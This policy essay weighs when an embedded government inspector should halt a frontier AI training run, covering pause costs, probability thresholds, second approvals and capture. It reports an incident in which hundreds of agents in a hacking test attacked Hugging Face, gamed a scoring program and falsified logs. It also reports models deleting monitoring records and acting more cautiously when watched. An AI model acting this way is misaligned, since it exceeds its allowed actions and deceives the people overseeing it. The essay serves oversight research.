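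Newer chips could make a pause far more expensive. On 28 November the H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and the newer B200 for $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At the B200's price, the same cluster would cost almost $23 million a day and just over $1 billion for 45 days. Obeying the order would then cost more per day than the bill's maximum daily fine of $10 million.

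These rents probably overstate what a frontier developer pays. AI labs mostly rent large clusters on four- or five-year contracts, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis. Owning the chips can also be cheaper. *The finances of AI*, a collection of industry estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. SemiAnalysis's power-use figures imply that a data centre of that size could hold about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If the owner spreads the upfront cost over five years, each chip costs about $2 an hour before interest. So $2.50 an hour is a reasonable guess at what the developer pays, while the higher rents show what someone else might pay for the chips during a pause.

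Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. A company spending that much could absorb $6 million for a day without much trouble, though $270 million would hurt.

Repeating an hour of training lost since the last checkpoint would cost $250,000 in the example. Restarting would cost less. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) timed each stage of a restart at Meta. The system had to replace the faulty chips, reconnect the cluster, load the checkpoint and complete a first training step that was slower than usual. Reconnecting took about 200 seconds with 98,000 chips, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000. The whole restart took up to ten minutes, which would cost up to about $42,000 in the example. Restarting after a pause of several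 weeks would probably take longer, if only because the engineers would have to get their chips back from other teams.

### How often large runs stop anyway

Hardware faults often interrupt large training runs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, recounts that Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 used 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta still kept the cluster training more than 90% of the time.

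Larger clusters lose much more of their training time to failures, according to newer figures from Salpekar and colleagues. A recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips lost only 3% to 5% of its training time. With 100,000 chips, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If each failure stops the whole cluster for ten minutes, the cluster trains for only eight minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time. Meta raised the share of time spent training to 80% by splitting the cluster into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so that the other groups can continue when a chip fails.

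Even if the run trains 80% of the time, it loses nearly five hours a day to faults, so a 24-hour hold would lose about as much training time as five days of faults. For the job on 32,000 chips, the same hold would lose as much as three to five weeks of faults.

These interruptions are good evidence that developers can stop and restart a run safely, but weaker evidence that they can tolerate a long pause, because each one lasts minutes and the developer has planned for it. Faults that corrupt the model's numbers are a closer comparison because somebody has to investigate them. Google estimated that a silent error of this kind occurred every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In Meta's job on 32,000 chips, numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and their investigations took several hours to several days.

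An investigation can also last much longer than the stop. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on newly introduced chips, reports a fault that took 11 days to diagnose but wasted only 0.4 days of training. An inspector could test a copy of a checkpoint while the run continued. This would delay training less than a hold, but it is a bad idea if the inspector is worried about what the model is doing in the meantime.

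### Other work for the chips

The figure of $6 million a day assumes that the chips sit idle during the pause, which is unlikely. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs used only a small part of research computing at three developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final runs that produced released models. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. A developer with a queue of experiments could move some of them onto the paused chips the same day.

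It could also rent the chips out, although the price would depend on the market. In the spring of 2026 suppliers had sold out, and SemiAnalysis heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters. By late November the shortage had eased. A Taiwanese newspaper article, 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), says that SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to about 35% and that Anthropic was reportedly giving up about 50,000 rented H200s. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that other developers had spare capacity too. A developer that suddenly offered 100,000 more chips for six weeks might have to accept a low price.

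If other work recovered 70% of the chips' value, the idle cost in the example would fall to $1.8 million a day, or $81 million for 45 days. The 70% is a guess, and the actual share would depend on what the order allows. A developer could use the free chips to run more copies of the suspect model, or to train a second model by the same method. Either use would reduce the cost of the pause but leave much of the danger in place. A well-drafted order would forbid both and let the company use the chips for anything else.

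### The delay to the product

A delay can cost the developer revenue, on top of the cost of idle chips. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter, as demand soared for its Claude 4.6 Opus model and its coding tool. If a new model would bring in $2 billion a year after running costs, each day's delay would cost the developer about $5.5 million, nearly doubling the cost of the pause. The developer would get most of that money later if the model sold for as long as it otherwise would have, but would lose it if the model's successor arrived on the original schedule.

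The public loses less from a pause than the developer does. Many customers would keep using the old model or buy a rival's, so some of the revenue the developer loses would go to other companies. An official estimating the loss to the country should count what users lose by waiting, which is probably much smaller than the developer's lost revenue.

A long pause also lets the training already done go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, while each dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing. Together, these changes cut the cost of the same result to about a quarter after a year. For the same reason, Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worth doing, because a developer that started later would overtake them. If costs fall by three quarters a year, the training completed before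 a 45-day stop would cost about 16% less to repeat afterwards. After 135 days, the longest the FRONTIER Act's first two orders could last together, it would cost about 40% less, and the developer might prefer to start again.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, reports that the most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. A 45-day stop costing $270 million could therefore be nearly as expensive as the training it interrupts.

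### When a stop is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the run will cause serious harm if it continues, H the size of that harm in dollars, s the share of it that a stop would avert, and C the cost of the stop. If the run continues, the expected loss is p·H. If it stops, the expected loss is C plus the harm that the stop fails to prevent. Stopping is better when

C + (1 − s)·p·H < p·H

which simplifies to

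p > C / (s·H)

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion of property damage. If a stop would avert half of that, a one-day stop costing $6 million is worth ordering when the probability of harm is above 1.2%. For a 45-day stop, the probability must be above 54%. The table includes only the cost of idle chips, at $2.50 per chip per hour, and is based on the assumption that a stop of any length averts half the harm.

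| Length of stop | Cost | Probability needed, $1 billion of harm | Probability needed, $10 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $6 million | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 3 days | $18 million | 3.6% | 0.36% |
| 14 days | $84 million | 16.8% | 1.7% |
| 45 days | $270 million | 54% | 5.4% |
| 135 days | $810 million | Never worth it | 16.2% |

The more a pause costs, the more likely the harm must be to justify it. If other work recovers 70% of the chips' value, a one-day pause to prevent $1 billion of harm is justified when the probability of that harm is at least 0.36%, and a 45-day pause when it is at least about 16%. If the developer's lost revenue counts in full, the threshold for one day is 2.3%, and no probability would justify 45 days.

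The share of the harm that a halt would avert matters just as much, and it depends on the danger. If halting the run averted only 5% of the harm from a theft of model weights, that harm would have to be at least 12% likely to justify even a one-day stop.

One day may not avert anything if nobody uses it to find out what is wrong. The main value of a short stop is that officials can test the model before deciding on a long one. Suppose a day of testing would show for certain whether the danger was real, and officials would extend the stop to 45 days only if it was. They would pay $6 million every time, and another $264 million only when the danger turned out to be real. With $1 billion of harm and half of it averted, starting this process is worthwhile when

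p × $500 million > $6 million + p × $264 million

which is true for any probability above about 2.5%. An official who had to choose at the outset between 45 days and nothing would need 54%. Real tests are less reliable, so the true figure would be higher than 2.5%, but the gap is large enough to survive a fairly poor test. This is a strong argument for making the first order short. It doesn't settle who should give that order, because a Secretary could also issue a provisional order and lift it the next day.

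### Deaths, very large harms and repeated stops

To apply this rule to a danger to life, somebody has to put a price on the deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $13.7 million in 2024. At that value, 50 deaths, roughly the FRONTIER Act's other threshold, come to $685 million. A one-day stop would then need a probability of about 1.8%, and a 45-day stop about 79%. Many people would reject those numbers, and they could reasonably object that the people who might die never agreed to the risk, whereas the company losing money on idle chips chose to train the model. The rule ignores this difference. A legislature could reasonably give deaths more weight than the department does.

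The rule also gives a very different result when the harm could be far larger than $1 billion. Suppose a run has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion, perhaps by helping someone start a pandemic. These add $20 million and $1 billion, respectively, to the expected harm. If a 45-day stop averts half of the total, it is worth $510 million and easily justifies its cost, but an official who considered only the likelier harm would have let the run continue.

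But if the possible harm is $1 trillion, a probability of about 1 in 1,850 is enough to justify a 45-day pause. No existing test could distinguish a probability that small from zero, and anyone who worries about AI in general could claim that every frontier run carries at least that much risk, in which case the rule would justify halting all of them. A law can avoid this by requiring evidence about the particular run, such as evidence that the model has deleted monitoring records, before anyone estimates a probability.

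An inspector who always acted at exactly 1.2%, and whose estimates were accurate, would catch a real danger once in about 83 one-day stops. Together, those stops would cost $500 million, the same as the harm they averted. The inspector would be doing the job correctly but would look wrong 82 times out of 83, and few agencies would put up with that for long. This calculation also assumes that each alarm is about a new danger. If the inspector stops a run ten times over the same suspicion, the developer pays for ten stops to avert the harm at most once.

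### Rivals at home and in China

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment mainly out of concern that less careful developers would take the lead, and that concern applies equally to a government-ordered pause. If a less careful rival pulls ahead, some of the harm that the pause averts at one company may happen at another. If that reduces the share of harm averted from a half to a quarter, every probability in the table doubles.

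The usual reply is that a day's delay is small compared with ordinary slippage. Developers rarely publish the planned and actual dates of their training runs, so the evidence is indirect, but it is fairly persuasive. Salpekar and colleagues describe a job on 32,000 chips that spent between 95% and 97% of its time training. Over a 90-day run, the difference between those two figures is nearly two days. On 100,000 chips, a run that needs 40 days of uninterrupted training would take 91 days if it spent 44% of its time training and 50 days if it spent 80%, so the choice of recovery software could change the length of a run far more than any short hold. In August 2026, OpenAI also chose to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

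Still, a day's delay does set a developer back, even if nobody would notice it among other delays. Suppose two American developers are equally likely to release first, and the gap between their release dates varies at random with a standard deviation of 30 days. A one-day stop raises the first developer's chance of coming second from 50% to about 51%. A 45-day stop raises it to 93%. The reply therefore holds for a short stop but not for a full provisional order, unless the government also stops the rival's run.

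The argument about China depends even more on the length of the stop, because a one-day hold at one American company would hardly matter next to the delays Chinese developers may be facing. They spend much less than the American leaders. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, according to Denain and Wu. American limits on access to advanced chips may also be slowing them down. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next model in November but may not do so until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to twelve or more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the same limits may free chips for American labs in the short term.

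A long stop could matter more. If American developers were six months ahead and all of them stopped, 45 days would use up a quarter of the lead and 135 days three quarters. If the order applied to only one company, the country would lose less of its lead because the others would keep training. Companies that are behind may also catch up with fewer resources by learning from the leaders. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, although they find the overall evidence on catching up inconclusive. Such copying could help a Chinese developer close the gap during a long pause, but rivals couldn't copy the paused model this way if nobody outside the company could use it.

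Even people who are reluctant to lose a single day of the lead over China can accept a one-day hold on modest evidence, while asking for much stronger evidence before a six-week stop. Suppose a six-month lead is worth $1 trillion, or about $5.5 billion a day. Preventing $1 billion of harm would then not justify even a one-day stop. But a lead would be worth that much only if the models were extremely powerful, and models that powerful could presumably do far more than $1 billion of harm. If the possible harm is also $1 trillion and a stop averts half of it, the probability of harm must be at least about 1.1% to justify a one-day stop and about 49% to justify a 45-day stop. These thresholds are close to those in the first example, where the only cost was idle chips.

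## Whether an inspector can judge a run, and whether a second approval helps

A rule for weighing the losses from a stop against the probability of harm helps an official only if they can tell a run with a 1% chance of serious harm from one with a 50% chance. Nobody can do that precisely. An inspector can separate runs that look ordinary from runs that don't, but will sometimes get it wrong. A second approval can catch those mistakes only if the second person examines the evidence for themselves.

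### What an inspector would have to read

Test scores mean little to an inspector who doesn't know how the test works. The attack on Hugging Face began in ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one particular flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs the flaw can't be used to break in. A model that scored 65% might therefore be doing as well as an honest model can, while one that scored 95% would almost certainly be cheating. An inspector who didn't know that some tasks were impossible would take the higher score as a sign of a better model.

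Models may also behave differently when the developer's staff are testing them. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. When that person appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average. But older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do, so the change in behaviour is harder to notice.

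An inspector may also struggle to interpret the training logs. For a reinforcement learning run, these record the model's scores, how long its tasks take and which machines have failed. If the average score jumps overnight, the model may have learned something, the engineers may have added easier tasks, or the model may have found a way to exploit a flaw in the scoring program. All of these can produce the same curve. An engineer could say at once whether the tasks had changed, while an inspector with only the log might need days to work it out.

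Transcripts give the most direct evidence of what agents are doing. They contain each agent's commands, the results and usually the model's written reasoning. But many transcripts from the July attack ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read.

Even an expert who reads the right passage can misunderstand it. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of some project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. One agent with that name had assigned work to hundreds of others. The transcripts also show agents working hard to satisfy a program they thought would read their transcripts and check how they had solved each task. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never set up such a check.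 They could have learned this only from someone who knew how OpenAI ran the test.

So an inspector needs the engineers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But the people who can explain a strange result usually want the run to continue. One OpenAI researcher mentioned to the investigators that the company had trained agents to cooperate with each other in certain cases. That might explain why the agents took instructions from strangers on a message board, but it might also make the behaviour sound more innocent than it was.

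An inspector can guard against this by asking for explanations that yield predictions, like the engineer's explanation of the deleted records in the Friday-night example. An inspector can test such a prediction on a copy of the checkpoint without being able to build a frontier model. Knowing which question to ask is much harder and probably takes someone who has trained large models.

### Pay and numbers

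Few such people work for governments. The ordinary federal pay scale in the United States stops just under $200,000 a year, and a senior researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that, much of it in shares. Nonprofit evaluators can pay more than the government but cannot offer shares. Developers publish little about pay, so the comparison is rough, but Wills describes stark differences in pay and expertise between supervisors and the industry. Wills suggests that agencies compete by offering public service and the authority to make decisions. If that is right, an inspector's job with the power to halt a run might attract better candidates than one limited to writing reports.

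Staff numbers are just as uneven. OpenAI employs several thousand people, while METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Neither team comes close, although a team that only had to spot trouble would need fewer specialities than one that had to certify everything. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government teams, has more than 100 technical staff to cover the whole industry.

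Leicht thinks CAISI has capable staff but that the politics of the Commerce Department hold it back. The outside evaluators are better placed, but there are very few of them. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo some way behind and the others much narrower.

California has dealt with the expertise gap by leaving more of the work to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state's frontier AI law relies on developers to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and has public bodies verify what they say. Even this requires California to build up its supply of evaluators.

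Staffing limits how qualified and how available a second approver can be. Covering one developer around the clock takes at least five inspectors, so the six companies that signed the September accord would need at least 30. A determined government could probably find 30 good people, but it would need many more to have someone equally qualified check each of their decisions at any hour.

### Six days at OpenAI

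The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best available evidence of what skilled outsiders can learn about a developer's models in a short time. On 29 July OpenAI reached an agreement with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The agreement let them investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and when, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had encouraged them.

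Under the agreement, the investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, how far the agents had got into its systems, or how well it was investigating and repairing the damage. They also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, which an official deciding whether to halt a training run would most want to know. The investigators could study only the period from 26 June, which excluded the message boards that agents had set up during training in May.

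OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, asked for more, and had about 285 by the end of the visit. Their first draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

During the second visit, the investigators tested whether their transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the agent for only three of the 15. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the final visit, it supplied many more, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators believe these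 cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

From that evidence, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Many recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own commands, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell.

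The investigators also never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. They couldn't question the model that did most of the attacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not search the company's systems, so they depended on OpenAI to supply the data and explain how it had chosen what to supply.

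The three investigators also depended on AI, because they could not read 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. In one case it overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

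OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report marks it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that no other industry would call this independent. Leicht complains that the evaluators got only six days and then had to go around explaining what they had not been allowed to do.

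These criticisms of the terms are fair, but the test of the transcripts is a good reason to take the findings seriously. The investigators exposed a large gap in their own evidence, and OpenAI then filled most of it. The excluded questions are a bigger weakness. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but OpenAI chose those advisers.

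An inspector deciding whether to pause a run has an easier job than these investigators, who were trying to reconstruct a week of activity by more than a thousand agents. The inspector would only have needed a handful of transcripts showing that supposedly isolated agents were talking to each other and breaking into another company's servers. Deciding what the behaviour meant for future training, and whether to stop for months, would have taken at least as long as the investigation did.

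### Whether agency leaders would judge better

If even a well-placed expert can misread the evidence, it makes some sense to leave the decision to a senior official who can consult several experts. A Secretary knows much less about the run than the inspector, but can ask specialists in computer security and reinforcement learning and someone from the intelligence agencies, then put the inspector's concerns to the company and hear its answer. The July investigation gives this some support, because OpenAI's comments on the drafts led to corrections and its data changed what the investigators believed.

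The experts still need time and access, though. A specialist who spends an hour with the inspector's summary will know less than the investigators did after two days at OpenAI, when they said they could not yet be confident. If the experts do get the logs and a copy of the checkpoint, their advice could be very good, but the inspector could use it just as well as the Secretary. A law could give every inspector a list of specialists who are required to take the inspector's calls.

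Hearing the developer's reply is useful too, but the inspector has usually heard it already. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff saw no reason to stop the hacking tests. A Secretary who had called the company that evening would presumably have got the same answer, perhaps from someone more senior who knew less about the details. The inspector would at least have known whether the on-call staff had been right about earlier alarms.

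Leaders have an advantage when the disagreement isn't technical. Two experts may agree that a run has a 5% chance of causing serious harm and still disagree about whether that justifies six weeks of delay, which knowing more about the logs doesn't settle. On the narrower question of whether something is wrong with the run, the expertise gap is a reason to consult more people but a weak reason to give the decision to leaders.

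### One approval or several

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) presents a simple economic model in which everyone makes mistakes and an organisation's structure determines how those mistakes combine. It compares a "hierarchy", which accepts a project only if two people in turn approve it, with a "polyarchy", in which either person can accept it alone. In the inspector's case, the project would be a stop order.

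Let p be the probability that one person would order a stop in a given case. If two people judge independently and are equally good, the probability of a stop is

if both must agree: p²

if either can act: p + (1 − p)·p = 2p − p²

The second is always larger, unless p is 0 or 1, for both safe and dangerous runs. Requiring both people to agree therefore reduces false stops but increases missed ones, and letting either person act does the reverse.

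Suppose an inspector considers whether to stop a run in 100,000 cases, and one case in 1,000 is dangerous. Suppose the inspector stops 80% of the dangerous cases and mistakenly stops 5% of the safe ones. All these rates are invented. The inspector would stop 80 of the 100 dangerous cases and 4,995 of the safe ones, or about 62 false stops for every correct one. The table gives the same calculation for other rules.

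| Who can stop a run | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | False stops per correct stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 80% | 5% | about 62 |
| Two inspectors, both must agree | 64% | 0.25% | about 4 |
| Three inspectors, any one can act | 99.2% | 14.3% | about 144 |
| Three inspectors, two must agree | 89.6% | 0.7% | about 8 |

A second approval removes 95% of the false stops and loses a fifth of the correct ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the share of cases that are dangerous, C the cost of a false stop, and D the value of a correct one, meaning the harm it averts minus what the stop costs. Requiring a second approval is better than relying on one inspector when

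(1 − q) × 0.0475 × C > q × 0.16 × D

where 0.0475 is the fall in the rate of false stops and 0.16 the fall in the rate of correct ones. If q is one in 1,000, this is true as long as D is less than about 297 times C. At $6 million for a one-day stop, the second approval is worth having unless a correct stop is worth more than about $1.8 billion.

The answer changes when there is good reason to suspect the run. Suppose the inspector considers a stop only after something like missing monitoring records, and one in 20 such cases is dangerous. A second approval is then worth having only if a correct stop is worth less than about 5.6 times what a false stop costs, or $34 million. People who propose these powers have far greater harms in mind. Requiring a second approval therefore makes sense when the suspicion is vague, but not when the model has done something that should never happen.

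Delay also weakens the case for a second approval. If waiting for it made a quarter of the correct stops come too late to help, the pair would prevent harm in only 48% of dangerous cases. In the original example, with one dangerous case in 1,000, the second approval would then stop being worthwhile at about $890 million rather than $1.8 billion.

As the last row of the table shows, letting any two of three inspectors halt a run would stop more of the dangerous runs than one inspector acting alone, and far fewer of the safe ones. This is expensive, because three qualified people have to examine every case. Still, a government that wanted a second opinion might do better to have a third inspector available, so that one hesitant or absent colleague couldn't block a stop.

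*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) gives the rule that an organisation should require the smallest number of approvals at which it can expect to gain by going ahead. The rule fits well with requiring more approvals for longer stops. In the example, the probability of danger is 0.1% before anyone inspects the run. It rises to about 1.6% if one inspector decides to stop it, about 20% if two inspectors examine it and both would stop it, and about 80% if three do. By the earlier thresholds for $1 billion of harm, one inspector's judgement would just about justify a one-day stop (1.2%), two would justify two weeks (16.8%), and all three would be needed for 45 days (54%).

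Sah also gives a reason to be wary of requiring several people to agree on anything new. Even experts find it harder to explain an unfamiliar idea to each other than a routine one, because they have no past cases to compare it with. Sah suspects that this makes each person more likely to turn down a good new idea, so an organisation with several layers of approval may reject almost all such ideas. For example, two leading journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous 1973 paper on pricing financial options before one of them changed its mind. An inspector trying to explain in June 2026 why a few notes between agents were alarming would have had the same difficulty.

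### When the second person relies on the first

The table assumes that the two inspectors make their mistakes independently. That is far from true when the second approval comes from an agency head who decides from the inspector's memo. If the inspector has misread the logs, the memo will contain the same mistake, and the head will have nothing to check it against.

If the second person checks the evidence in 20% of cases and otherwise signs without checking, the pair would stop 76.8% of dangerous runs and just over 4% of safe ones. That makes about 53 false stops for each correct one, compared with 62 for the inspector alone and 4 for two people who judge independently. The second approval would lose most of its benefit but still delay the decision.

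Refusing requests is no better if the head can't tell good ones from bad ones. Turning down half of them at random would reduce the stops to 40% of dangerous runs and 2.5% of safe ones. There would still be 62 false stops for every correct one, and many more dangerous runs would continue.

A second approval can make the first person less careful. A 1985 version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* works out what standard of evidence each person would choose. People who can accept a project alone set a higher standard than people who know that somebody else must also approve it. A lower standard is sensible when the other person checks. But if an inspector who expected a check began to recommend stopping 85% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones, and the head signed every recommendation, there would be about 118 false stops for each correct one. That is nearly twice as many as from a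 careful inspector acting alone.

Two people can also make the same mistake without talking to each other if they read the same faulty monitoring record, hear the same wrong explanation from an engineer, or use the same AI model to summarise the transcripts. Anyone who had checked the July investigation by giving the transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol again might well have repeated its errors.

The second reviewer should therefore start from the raw evidence and give an opinion before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. Ideally, they would also speak to a different engineer and use a different AI model. The transcript test at OpenAI worked roughly like this. The investigators suspected that their set of transcripts was incomplete, and OpenAI checked with a larger sample of its own instead of only commenting on their result. Once both reviewers have given their opinions, they should share everything,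 because each may have noticed something the other missed.

An agency head could arrange such a review by sending the checkpoint and logs to two technicians who hadn't seen the memo. The accuracy might then come close to the figures for independent inspectors, but it would come from the technicians. The head's signature would mainly make someone politically answerable for the decision.

### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

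Most field evidence on how well inspectors use their judgement comes from older industries. One of the best studies took place in Gujarat, an Indian state with strict pollution limits. The state's regulator can close a plant, cut off its water or electricity, or make it install cleaner equipment, but has too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules require.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test the effects of increasing its inspections and giving it less choice about where to send them. J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments, describes the design in its summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to receive extra inspections and left the other 479 under the usual system. Each plant in the first group would get at least one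 inspection in the first quarter of the year and then had a 66% chance of another in each remaining quarter, or about three a year on average. The regulator did not choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

The number of inspections more than doubled. The 2014 working paper by Duflo and colleagues reports that the regulator cited plants in the first group for violations more often, but was no more likely to find plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit.

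This seems to be because the regulator had been choosing fairly well which plants to inspect. Under the usual system, half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Simulations in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), based on the experiment, suggest that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. The earlier paper, which used records of 10,000 dealings between plants and the regulator, estimated that an average extra inspection cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one, because it was less likely to catch an extreme polluter.

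This is good evidence for letting inspectors decide where to look. An inspector at an AI developer who had a fixed list of runs to sample and forms to fill in would probably miss problems that an experienced inspector would go straight to. It is much weaker evidence for letting one inspector halt a run. The experiment changed how the regulator chose plants to visit, not who could close them. The regulator was also an agency that could compare hundreds of plants, many of which it had visited before. An inspector at a single developer would have only a few large runs to learn from, and each might use new methods.

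The study also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Better monitoring might also help an AI inspector more than a second approval would. If better records raised the share of dangerous runs that one inspector stops from 80% to 90%, and cut the share of safe runs the inspector stops from 5% to 2%, there would be about 22 false stops for each correct one instead of 62. Requiring two independent approvals without better records would reduce that number to about 4, but the inspectors would miss 36% of the dangerous runs, compared with 10% for one inspector with better records.

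## Whether an embedded inspector would use the power, or misuse it

Better records help only if the inspector is willing to act on them. Investigators found that federal mine officials had left some of their strongest enforcement powers unused before the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, which killed 29 people. An inspector at an AI developer might similarly hold back because of capture, in which an inspector or agency comes to serve the interests of the firm it oversees. The inspector could also misuse the power by halting a safe run for money, to help a rival, or out of personal conviction.

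### Friends, jobs, information and pay

Friendship can lead even an honest inspector to favor the developer. Someone who has lunch with the engineers every day will come to like some of them, and may start to see problems the way they do. The inspector may then excuse missing monitoring records as the result of a colleague's bad week. The same can happen to agency heads, who meet chief executives and lobbyists far more often than they meet anyone worried about a particular run.

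The hope of a job in industry also affects both inspectors and agency heads. An inspector on a federal salary could earn several times as much at the company and may not want to annoy a future employer. Agency heads move to industry too, where their contacts make them more valuable.

An inspector depends on the company for information more than an agency head does. The inspector needs engineers to explain the logs, and engineers can be slow to answer someone who makes trouble. Outside evaluators are in a weaker position still, because Anthropic and OpenAI let them in voluntarily and need not invite them back. An agency head doesn't need the engineers' help every day, but one with few expert staff may end up relying on the company's interpretation of the evidence.

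Inspectors have a conflict of interest when the company they check pays them. A government salary avoids this, but the FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers retain their own IVOs, presumably at their own expense. Companies don't pay agency heads, but they can give money to the politicians who appoint them. Google, Meta and Microsoft each gave $1 million towards President Trump's second inauguration. Companies can also ally themselves with an administration by backing its other plans. An inspector has no campaign or programme for a company to support, but a company that failed to win over the inspector could still try the inspector's superiors.

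### The New York Fed and Carmen Segarra

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest American banks, asked the Columbia finance professor David Beim why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. The roughly two dozen people Beim interviewed described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. One recalled seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if some turned out to be disruptive.

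Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, seemed to be such a person. The New York Fed hired her in 2011 and placed her inside Goldman Sachs, where she secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, according to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*. This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* describes how examiners responded to an unusual Goldman deal that the senior Fed official stationed there called "legal but shady".

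Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked a policy for handling conflicts of interest. In a 40-minute meeting, her boss repeatedly tried to persuade her to change that finding, according to ProPublica's reporting, reproduced in Boing Boing (2014). She offered to go through her evidence with more senior officials and to accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings. The New York Fed fired her a week later, after seven months in the job. In a statement quoted by PBS, it said it fired her entirely because of her performance. Some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive. Segarra sued, but ProPublica reported that a judge dismissed the case without ruling on its merits because the facts did not fit the statute she had relied on.

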